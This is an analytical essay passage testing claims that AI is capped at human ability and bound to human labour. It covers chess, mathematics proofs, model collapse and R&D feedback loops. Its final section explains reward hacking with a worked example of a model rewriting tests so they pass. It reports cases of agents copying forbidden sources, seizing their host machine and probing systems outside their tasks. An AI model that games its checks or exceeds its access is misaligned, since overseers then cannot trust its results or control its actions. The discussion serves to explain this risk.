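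At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained only on players rated up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. For the 1000 model, this is a gain of 450 to 500 points, and a player with that advantage should win roughly nine games in ten. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

A model can play better than the people it learned from if their mistakes differ. Suppose a position has one good move, and each of three players finds it 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each player makes a favourite mistake, and no two players share the same one. In the pooled data, the good move has a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake 20 per cent, so a model at a very low temperature always plays the good move. If all three players made the same mistake, it would have a probability of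 60 per cent, and the model would always play it.

The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably the ones where weak players blunder. The researchers also found less variety in the moves of the 1500 group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. Presumably, players in the 1500 group more often make the same errors as each other.

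Pasquinelli thinks AI purges a society's extremes, and a low temperature does have this effect. In chess it mostly removed blunders, so the model played better than any player in its training data. But a low temperature would also remove a brilliant move that only one player in a hundred sees. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their result isn't evidence that a model could find a solution beyond the reach of human experts. Lower temperatures also helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles, but that experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

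So a system can exceed everyone it learned from, at least in chess. This doesn't show that it can exceed the best people in a field, since many human players are rated far above 1500.

### What reinforcement learning changes

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go from the rules alone, without any human games. It began with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and adjusted its network to favour the moves that led to wins. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network on the games of strong human players. That network predicted expert moves more accurately but lost to the self-taught one.

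The ceiling claim is about systems that learn from human work, so AlphaGo Zero, which didn't, is not a direct counterexample. It does show that human ability was not the maximum in Go, and that a system could reach that level without human examples. The method is hard to apply outside games. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and determine who won without human help, but nobody can run a million murder trials to find out which way of questioning witnesses works best.

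Developers of language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, a model's probabilities no longer reflect what people would write. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect imitator would stay at that rate. But if developers let the model make 10,000 attempts and use an automatic check to find the ten or so that succeed, they can train it to make similar attempts more often, until it solves the problem most of the time.

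If the chance of success were one in a trillion, however, there would in practice be no successes to reward. Human text affects where the model's search begins, and some solutions may be too far from anything people have written for the model to find. This is a more plausible ceiling than average human ability, but it doesn't have to match the limit of what humans can do, and developers can raise it by training the model on easier problems first.

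### Open problems in mathematics

Success in mathematics can be almost as clear-cut as the result of a game. People or machines can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer then checks each step. If the program compiles, the proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

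In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The people who set those problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not rule out a ceiling at the level of the best mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this limitation by using 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. All come from problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about them, picked the 68 from 652 open problems and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent.

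The fall from 97.6 per cent to 3 per cent may have causes other than a ceiling at human ability, since the Erdős test also requires a complete formal proof within a budget of $300. If the ceiling claim were true, the models would have solved none of the conjectures. According to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt at each conjecture, lasting at most 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. No model that Epoch had tested by the end of October had training data recent enough to include a solution.

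The last point matters because of a mistaken claim in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions Bloom hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but all the solutions were the work of humans.

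By 29 October 2026, Epoch's page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. The page counts solutions by anyone, not only AI, but it credits many of the 17 to a single release from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October.

The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, some of them partial. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant. The numbers therefore don't provide a success rate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors within 24 hours, and that it revised 14 others. None of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos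 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof doesn't always verify the argument in the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code and the written proof do not match. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI has also claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework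 in particle physics, but has kept its 1,147 pages private, so nobody outside a small committee can assess it.

The later result with the best independent check is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Sutherland ran his own checks on all 175,187 modules and found no errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

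This proof is harder to interpret because a person and a machine produced it together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge says they divided the work. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge devised a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, thinks nobody fully understands the proof yet. It also mentions a rival proof that appeared on the same day. If that proof is correct and people produced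 it without AI, the hypothesis was within human reach.

The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the two Erdős solutions are clearer evidence against the claim that learning from human work limits a system to human ability, because a model produced them on its own, working on a fixed statement under conditions set in advance. Mathematicians might eventually have solved those conjectures, but if "human ability" covers everything people might do one day, no result could contradict the claim. The definition of superintelligence instead uses the best human performance, a standard that can be tested.

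### How much of this is human mathematics

In a *Financial Times* article summarised in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. An analysis reported in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* ("Will AI take over research, or speed it up?") is good evidence for this view. It found that OpenAI's manuscripts cite the Kyoto mathematician Osamu Fujino more than anyone else, with 120 citations across 37 manuscripts.

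The automatic check also depends on human work. Volunteers spent years translating mathematics into Mathlib, the Lean library that the Riemann proof uses, reducing the reasoning to steps a machine can verify. This fits Bolle's advice to organise first and mechanise afterwards. Proving theorems in Lean is also a better example than Pasquinelli's school exams of an activity formal enough to suit a machine.

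All this supports the labour theory of automation, but it doesn't show that learning from human work limits a system to human ability, because mathematicians have long used their teachers' theorems to prove things their teachers couldn't.

People also choose the tasks. Bloom selected the Erdős conjectures, and Alpöge pointed Claude towards Stepanov's argument. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement saying that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks. Choosing a task doesn't limit how well somebody else performs it, just as a patient's decision to have an operation doesn't limit the surgeon's skill. But deciding which questions are worth answering is a large part of mathematics, and these tests don't measure it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own questions, because they doubt that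 anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

### Average style and average ability

The evidence that best fits Pasquinelli's word "average" comes from creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that in the long run this threatens human creativity. In its main example, answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters.

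The finding has since become less certain. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the metaphors and found that several methods of analysis contradict the two-cluster description. They also object that the main measurements compare answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

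Answers can be similar without being mediocre. A hundred accountants who add up a column correctly all get the same total. In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature made the model's moves more uniform and its play stronger. Uniformity is a fault in work that needs variety, such as poetry or brainstorming. It is also a fault when several models make the same mistake, because asking a second model then won't reveal the error. Pasquinelli's worry that AI normalises culture could therefore be right even though his description of AI's ability is wrong.

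Today's systems also perform very unevenly, and an average hides this. The model behind OpenAI's manuscripts may have settled hundreds of open questions, yet Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of its texts as AI rubbish. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A person who could prove such theorems but not explain them would be a genius in one respect and weak in another, so "average" would be a poor description of their ability.

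### From one field to nearly all of them

Yates (2026) expects in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He may be right about mathematics, but how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Calculators were better than people at arithmetic long before any machine could fold a shirt. Pasquinelli himself mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning can require relatively little computation while perception and movement require a great deal.

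Superintelligence requires a system to exceed the best people in nearly all cognitive fields, and mathematics is unusual because answers can be checked automatically. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether an argument works, and a historian may never find out. In such fields developers have to reward a model for pleasing human judges, who can't reliably recognise an answer better than their own. The ceiling claim could therefore still be true in a weaker form, that models exceed people where something other than human opinion can score their attempts, and elsewhere level off near the best of their sources.

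Forecasting could test this version, because predictions can be checked against what happens. Researchers could give a model and the best human forecasters the same information and time, and ask them to predict things like election results, drug trial outcomes and verdicts in pending court cases. If the model predicted clearly more accurately across many subjects that its developers had never used for reinforcement learning, the modest version would be false too. If successive generations of models only matched the best forecasters, while machines kept improving at mathematics, the modest version would look right.

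Researchers could also extend the chess experiment by training a model only on what physicists had written before 1900 and testing whether it could work out relativity from the experimental results of the time. Success would show that a system can go beyond everyone it learned from in a science, not only in a game. If the model failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1900 might be too little to train a capable model.

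## Whether AI must keep drawing on human labour

A system that outperforms everyone it learned from might still need people to keep working for it. Pasquinelli thinks every AI system does, and his main evidence is model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on AI-generated content. In his prize lecture, he calls model collapse a "tangible analogy and evidence" for a crisis of automation and links it to the way older machines fell behind as the division of labour changed.

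But a machine can fall behind society without any model collapse, just as a perfectly copied street map goes out of date when the town builds new roads. Pasquinelli's argument about society concerns this kind of problem. Model collapse comes from training models on the output of earlier models, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* article he cites, say that it happens even when the thing the models are learning about stays the same. Collapse therefore can't be evidence that AI has to keep up with changes in how people work.

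### Copies of copies

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used that model to write another dataset, and continued for nine generations.

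They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, the extra training lowered the original model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw a random tenth of the original articles and trained for twice as long, the deterioration was minor.

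The text itself got much stranger. The original model continued a passage about medieval church towers with some dubious facts about architecture. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare things. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a language, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word doesn't appear is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model that only counts words would then give it a probability of zero and never write it, so no later generation could learn it. Shumailov and colleagues also identify two lesser causes. A model may be too simple to represent the data exactly, and training methods have their own biases.

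The same thing happens to measurements. Suppose the heights of a population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. A very simple generative model records only the average and the variance (the square of the standard deviation, here 100) and generates 100 new heights from them. A second model fits a bell curve to those heights and generates 100 more, and so on.

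The heights in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. If each model calculates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the sample size n, the expected variance therefore shrinks each time:

expected new variance = (n − 1) ÷ n × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

After 100 generations, the variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the original, so the standard deviation is about 6 centimetres. About one person in 740 is taller than two metres in the original population, compared with about one in three million in the last generation if the average is still 170 centimetres. The average would also drift, because each sample's average differs slightly from that of the population it was drawn from.

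Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead, which keeps the expected variance at 100 but doesn't prevent the collapse. Suppose each generation's variance were equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5 times the last. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall multiply to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the variance shrinks in most chains while a few chains with very large variances keep the average up. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, even when dividing by n − 1, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the process continues forever, whatever the sample size.

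However, it may take a very long time. With samples of a million heights, dividing by n reduces the expected variance by only 0.01 per cent over 100 generations. AI companies can generate enormous samples, so how quickly real models lose information probably depends more on the other errors.

In this example, any new information about the real population would stop the decline. An automatic camera that measured passers-by could provide it as well as a person with a tape measure. Living labour is one source of outside information, but model collapse doesn't show that it is the only one.

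### Adding to the old data

In the harsher of the two experiments, each generation discards the original articles and trains only on the previous model's output. Companies have no reason to do that when they can keep the old text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacing the old data with adding model output to it.

Researchers trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next when each new set of generated stories replaced the last, but it stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones. Adding data also kept the error steady in a model of the shapes of molecules. With pictures of faces, it slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

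Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Take the expected squared error of the first model as 1. If every generation replaces the data, every generation adds about 1 more, so the error after n generations is about n. If the new data join the old, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total when it arrives. Its random errors move the fit only a tenth as far, which adds a hundredth to the squared error. The total is then

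1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generating ever larger datasets while keeping none of the originals isn't enough, because the tenth batch then adds a tenth, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

| Generations | Replacing the data | Larger datasets, none of the originals | Adding to the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
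| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The original data are therefore important, but on this account people don't have to keep adding to them to prevent the models from collapsing. The result isn't universal, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, with a different design and much less data, in which models deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

The children's stories complicate the question because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, rather than people. The stories still depended indirectly on human labour, since those models had learned from human writing.

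Pasquinelli said in November 2025 that collapse was already making the output of language models less consistent. By then, ChatGPT and its rivals had been adding text to the web for three years. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra solved two open Erdős conjectures. That is hard to reconcile with a general decline, although it doesn't measure consistency. Pasquinelli's forecast that uncontaminated writing will become more valuable is easier to defend, because companies could want it even if they didn't need it.

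### Problems that a model sets itself

Machine-made data can improve a model, rather than just keep it from getting worse, only if there is some way to tell which answers are right. An automatic check can pick these out, as in reinforcement learning, so that further training doesn't repeat the mistakes. Copying machine-made data indiscriminately makes a model worse.

People usually still write the problems for this kind of training. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that job too. They doubted that experts could keep producing enough good problems, and suspected that a system more intelligent than humans would learn little from problems written by humans. They therefore saw human data as a possible obstacle to further progress, which is almost the reverse of Pasquinelli's view.

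In their method, one model both proposes tasks and solves them. It first writes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to get the output. The model then receives part of this information and has to work out the rest, and Python checks every answer. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so that an input of 5 gives 13. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the 5, find an input that makes the program return 13, or write the program from a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs.

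The reward for proposing a task depends on r, the share of attempts at it that succeed:

reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, while one that it always or never solves scores zero. This favours tasks that are difficult but possible, and the tasks can become harder as the model improves. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one initial example, a program that returns its input.

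They compared the results with those of models that other researchers had trained on problems people had collected. The table includes the best of these for each of two starting models. The score averages performance on three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Further training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 collected problems | 48.6 |
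| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own tasks | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 collected problems | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Its own tasks | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise their highest score, 50.4, which came from the model that already specialised in programming. When they started from the ordinary model, their method did slightly worse than training on human problems. With a different starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, their method raised the score from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human problems reached 20.5. The method is therefore competitive but not clearly better. Its most surprising success was in mathematics, where the programming model gained 15.2 points although all its practice tasks were about code.

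The "zero" in the name applies only to the last stage of training. The starting models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and how much the method helped varied greatly between them. Programmers had created Python, and the researchers chose the types of task, wrote the instructions and blocked programs that might damage the computer. But people had finished all this labour before the last stage began, and nobody had to write problems or mark answers while it ran.

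AlphaGo Zero had also taught itself, but only within the rules of one game, while Python can run a vast range of programs. But Zhao and colleagues excluded programs whose output varies at random, because their answers are hard to check. Where no automatic check exists, developers can train a second model to imitate human judges. Zhao and colleagues warn that this invites "hacking", in which a model finds answers that score well without being good, so people have to keep checking the second model's judgements.

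### The people who still work on the models

These checks are part of a larger business. The Mechanical Turk workers who labelled images for ImageNet needed patience more than specialist knowledge, because most people can recognise a dog. Training on problems in mathematics or programming also needs experts to write or select the questions and check the answers.

It is hard to find out how much of this work AI companies buy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found hardly any estimates of what the leading companies spend on data. They suggest that researchers could piece together a partial figure from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Without such figures over time, neither Pasquinelli nor his critics can show whether the companies' need for data workers is growing or shrinking.

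The Babbage principle suggests that total spending could be a misleading measure of dependence on human labour. An employer who can get easy labels from a model will pay people only for judgements the model can't make. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 labellers who cost $5,000 a year each with 50 specialists who cost $200,000 each. Its spending doubles from $5 million to $10 million, while its number of workers falls by 95 per cent. A critic of the industry could cite the higher spending as proof that the company still depends on human labour, even though the company could point to the smaller workforce as proof of automation.

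Researchers and engineers are living labour too. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. The estimates also show that the total staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, even though these companies were the best placed to replace their workers with AI.

AI nevertheless does much more of the work than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from a chatbot, to using agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its programming agent, Claude Code. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent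 of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

The increase is striking, but Anthropic was reporting on its own product and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. People also supervised the work that Claude "led". The share of code is easier to measure but harder to interpret, since somebody who spends a week deciding what to build and then has Claude write it in an hour has still done most of the work.

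Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At $150 an hour, $600 would buy four hours of a person's time. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily, but not that their research has sped up as much as their spending has risen.

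AI looks less impressive in a contest with a measurable result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements had made the process 33 times faster. The Decoder reports on a study of the contest by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1 per cent of extra speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Programmers had presumably found the easier improvements by then, so the test was demanding.

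Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the common view that agents can now advance AI research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They liken an agent to a robot picking apples in an orchard. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the owner still needs some human pickers, though fewer than before. The claim that AI must keep drawing on human labour requires some research tasks to stay permanently beyond agents, and evidence about what agents can do today can't establish that.

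### Whether the research can sustain itself

In their longer paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI research would start to accelerate by itself. Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is a product:

strength = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms is greater than 1. These are the return to research, the effect of algorithms on AI capability, and the effect of capability on research productivity. "The Labour Theory of Automation and the Possibility of Superintelligence" takes the return to research to be 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines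 results from many tests into one score, and puts the effect of algorithms on that score at about 6.5. The third term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent, which is below that threshold.

The strength of the loop is therefore about 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59. An improvement of 100 units eventually produces roughly another 59, which produce another 34, and so on, for a total of about 240. At 20 per cent per point, the strength would be 1.3, and each round would be larger than the last.

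All these inputs are uncertain, and the 9 per cent figure relies on reports of how much faster AI makes engineers. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose". They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 15 per cent threshold is the point at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning only that progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. A company could cross it and still need all 1,000 of its researchers. It could also replace them all without any acceleration, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

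Under another of their definitions, which is closer to Pasquinelli's question, AI research is automatable once AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people afterwards because of regulation or slow adoption, so a company that employs human researchers may not need them.

Until that point, even a small human contribution can matter a lot. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people have to do 10 days of it because AI lacks the judgement to choose between ideas. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less than 10 days, and without those people it would never finish. A statistic such as "AI does 90 per cent of the work" is therefore little evidence that the project could do without people.

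A shortage of computers, rather than people, might also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work, and 10 per cent for the final training of models. Even a large number of automated researchers would have to wait for computers to test their ideas on.

### Past labour, fresh data, and chips and power

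Pasquinelli's statement that automation is never autonomous combines different kinds of dependence on human labour, which could end at different times or not at all. Today's language models all depend on past labour because they learned from what people had written, and this can't change for an existing model. A future model could in principle avoid this dependence. A convincing demonstration would be a system that learned only from simulations and scientific instruments but could do most of what language models do now. Training on text from an older language model wouldn't count, because that text would still depend indirectly on human work, as the children's stories did.

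AI can depend on past labour without depending on anyone who is alive. A cathedral depends on the work of its masons, but it stays up without them. The same is true of a model and the writers it learned from. Their work is dead labour, so the model's dependence on it can't support a claim about living labour.

The need for fresh data is strongest where the subject is people themselves, as with next year's fashions, and weakest where a computer can check the answers. *Absolute Zero* suggests that at least part of the training in programming can already be done without new problems written by people.

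Such information doesn't have to come from labour, though. Someone who buys a coat tells a clothing company something about fashion without working for it. Pasquinelli could answer that all social life now counts as labour, because companies profit from data about it. The dependence claim would then be true for as long as AI deals with human affairs, but much less interesting. Needing fresh data is not the same as depending on labour, since a weather forecast needs new measurements every day and the weather being measured isn't labour.

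Fields such as teaching and law support Pasquinelli's case better, because skilled people have to judge the answers, and that judging is work in the ordinary sense. Researchers could test how long this will last by training two groups of models on the same human data up to a certain date. One group would then receive new human writing and judgements, while the other would have only its own output, automatic checks and instrument readings. After several generations, independent experts would mark both groups on new problems. If the isolated group kept up in mathematics but fell behind in law, models would still need fresh human judgement, but only in certain fields. If it kept up in both, Pasquinelli would be wrong about law as well. The experts' work in marking the test would not support his claim, because their marks would not be used in training.

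AI also depends on living labour for its chips and power supply. Miners dig up the metals, factory workers make the chips, and electricians and engineers keep the data centres running. A model can answer questions for years without new text to train on, but it stops at once if the electricity fails and there is no backup. Power workers could therefore halt a data centre in an afternoon, while writers would hardly slow the industry by refusing to publish for a year.

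This is the strongest support for the dependence claim today, although it is unrelated to model collapse. This form of dependence will probably also last the longest, because ending it would require machines that can mine, build and repair as well as reason. The labour theory of automation does not show that such machines are impossible. It suggests how they might be developed, since these jobs are already divided into many tasks that engineers can study one at a time.

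A data centre that ran for a month with nobody inside would be weak evidence that AI no longer needs human labour, because most of its parts last for years. A chip factory that operated and repaired itself without staff would be better evidence. AI would be independent of human labour only if the whole supply chain, from the mine to the power station, ran for longer than its parts last and replaced them without human help.

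## Whether a system made from social labour can pursue its own ends

An AI system could depend on miners and electricians for decades and still act against their interests, as a tapeworm harms the host it can't live without. The autonomy claim is that a system can't turn against its makers in this way. Pasquinelli's phrase "never autonomous" seems to support this claim, but "autonomous" has at least three meanings, and he argues mainly about two of them.

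A system could be autonomous in three senses. It could be self-made, owing its origin to no one else; self-sufficient, needing nothing from others to continue; or wayward, acting towards ends that its makers didn't intend and can't readily correct. A teenager can be wayward without being self-made or self-sufficient. She got her language and schooling from other people, and her parents pay for her food, but she may take up smoking against their wishes and they may be unable to stop her.

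Pasquinelli says in his prize lecture that "the constitution of AI is the global division of labour", which means that no AI is self-made. He also argues that AI needs living labour, which means that no AI is self-sufficient. He is right about today's systems. But people who fear superintelligence can accept both points, because a very capable system would be dangerous if it pursued ends its makers didn't intend, even if it still depended on human labour. That dependence would help its makers stop it if they noticed the problem in time and were willing to cut off what it needed.

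Pasquinelli doesn't always require self-sufficiency for autonomy. In the same lecture he approves of the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel's view that workers' struggles are "relatively autonomous" from the ups and downs of the economy. The workers who went on strike had grown up in that economy and lived on wages from the employers they were fighting. If they could be autonomous despite that dependence, then dependence alone can't rule out autonomy in a machine.

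### A company that acts against everyone in it

A company consists of people and would stop without them, yet it can do something that all of them oppose. Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product. The company's rule is to launch if the product is safe, legal and profitable, and the directors vote on each condition separately.

| Director | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | In favour of launching? |
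|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each director thinks the product fails a different condition, so all three oppose the launch. But every condition gets two votes out of three, so the rule requires the company to go ahead. Nobody lied or reasoned badly, and nobody secretly wanted this result.

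Three people in one room would probably notice and vote again. In a large company, different departments may answer the three questions months apart, and an employee who objects at the end may risk her job. A Marxist could fairly add that most companies pursue profit, which their owners want, so a company rarely has a purpose that nobody wants. But the example only has to show that an organisation can depend on people without being under their control.

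A company is in one respect easier to stop than a software agent, because it can act only through its staff, any of whom may refuse. If nobody will load the lorries, the product stays in the warehouse. An agent with access to the right tools carries out the steps itself.

### How training can produce an aim that nobody chose

Braverman described Taylor's scientific management as separating conception from execution, with managers planning the method and workers following it. Reinforcement learning partly reverses this, because developers choose the reward and the system finds the method, which may be one nobody would have allowed.

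Developers can't directly measure what they want, such as careful and honest work, so they reward something measurable that usually accompanies it. Suppose they want a model to repair faulty programs, and they reward it whenever the repaired program passes some tests. An honest repair passes 40 per cent of the time. The model can also rewrite the tests to be easier, and the program then passes 90 per cent of the time, but at first the model does this in only 5 of every 100 attempts.

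The 95 honest attempts earn 95 × 0.4 = 38 rewards on average, and the 5 cheats earn 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. If we assume for simplicity that each round of training makes a method's share of attempts equal to its share of the rewards, cheating rises to 4.5 ÷ 42.5, or about 11 per cent of attempts, after one round. The ratio of cheats to honest attempts grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 each round, so after four rounds the model cheats in 57 per cent of its attempts, although nobody wanted it to cheat.

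The developers can withhold the reward whenever they detect a cheat. In this example, they have to catch more than about 56 per cent of cheats for cheating to earn less reward on average than honest work. But only undetected cheats earn a reward, so training may also favour cheats that are hard to detect.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI published cases from its own training in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social-media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and was rewarded.

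OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning its models had written out during training. It found that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the attack, and that in one of them agents also increasingly probed computer systems outside their tasks. This fits the explanation based on rewards. But OpenAI didn't compare the model with a copy trained on the same tasks without the loopholes, so other changes during training could also have contributed.

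### The attack on Hugging Face

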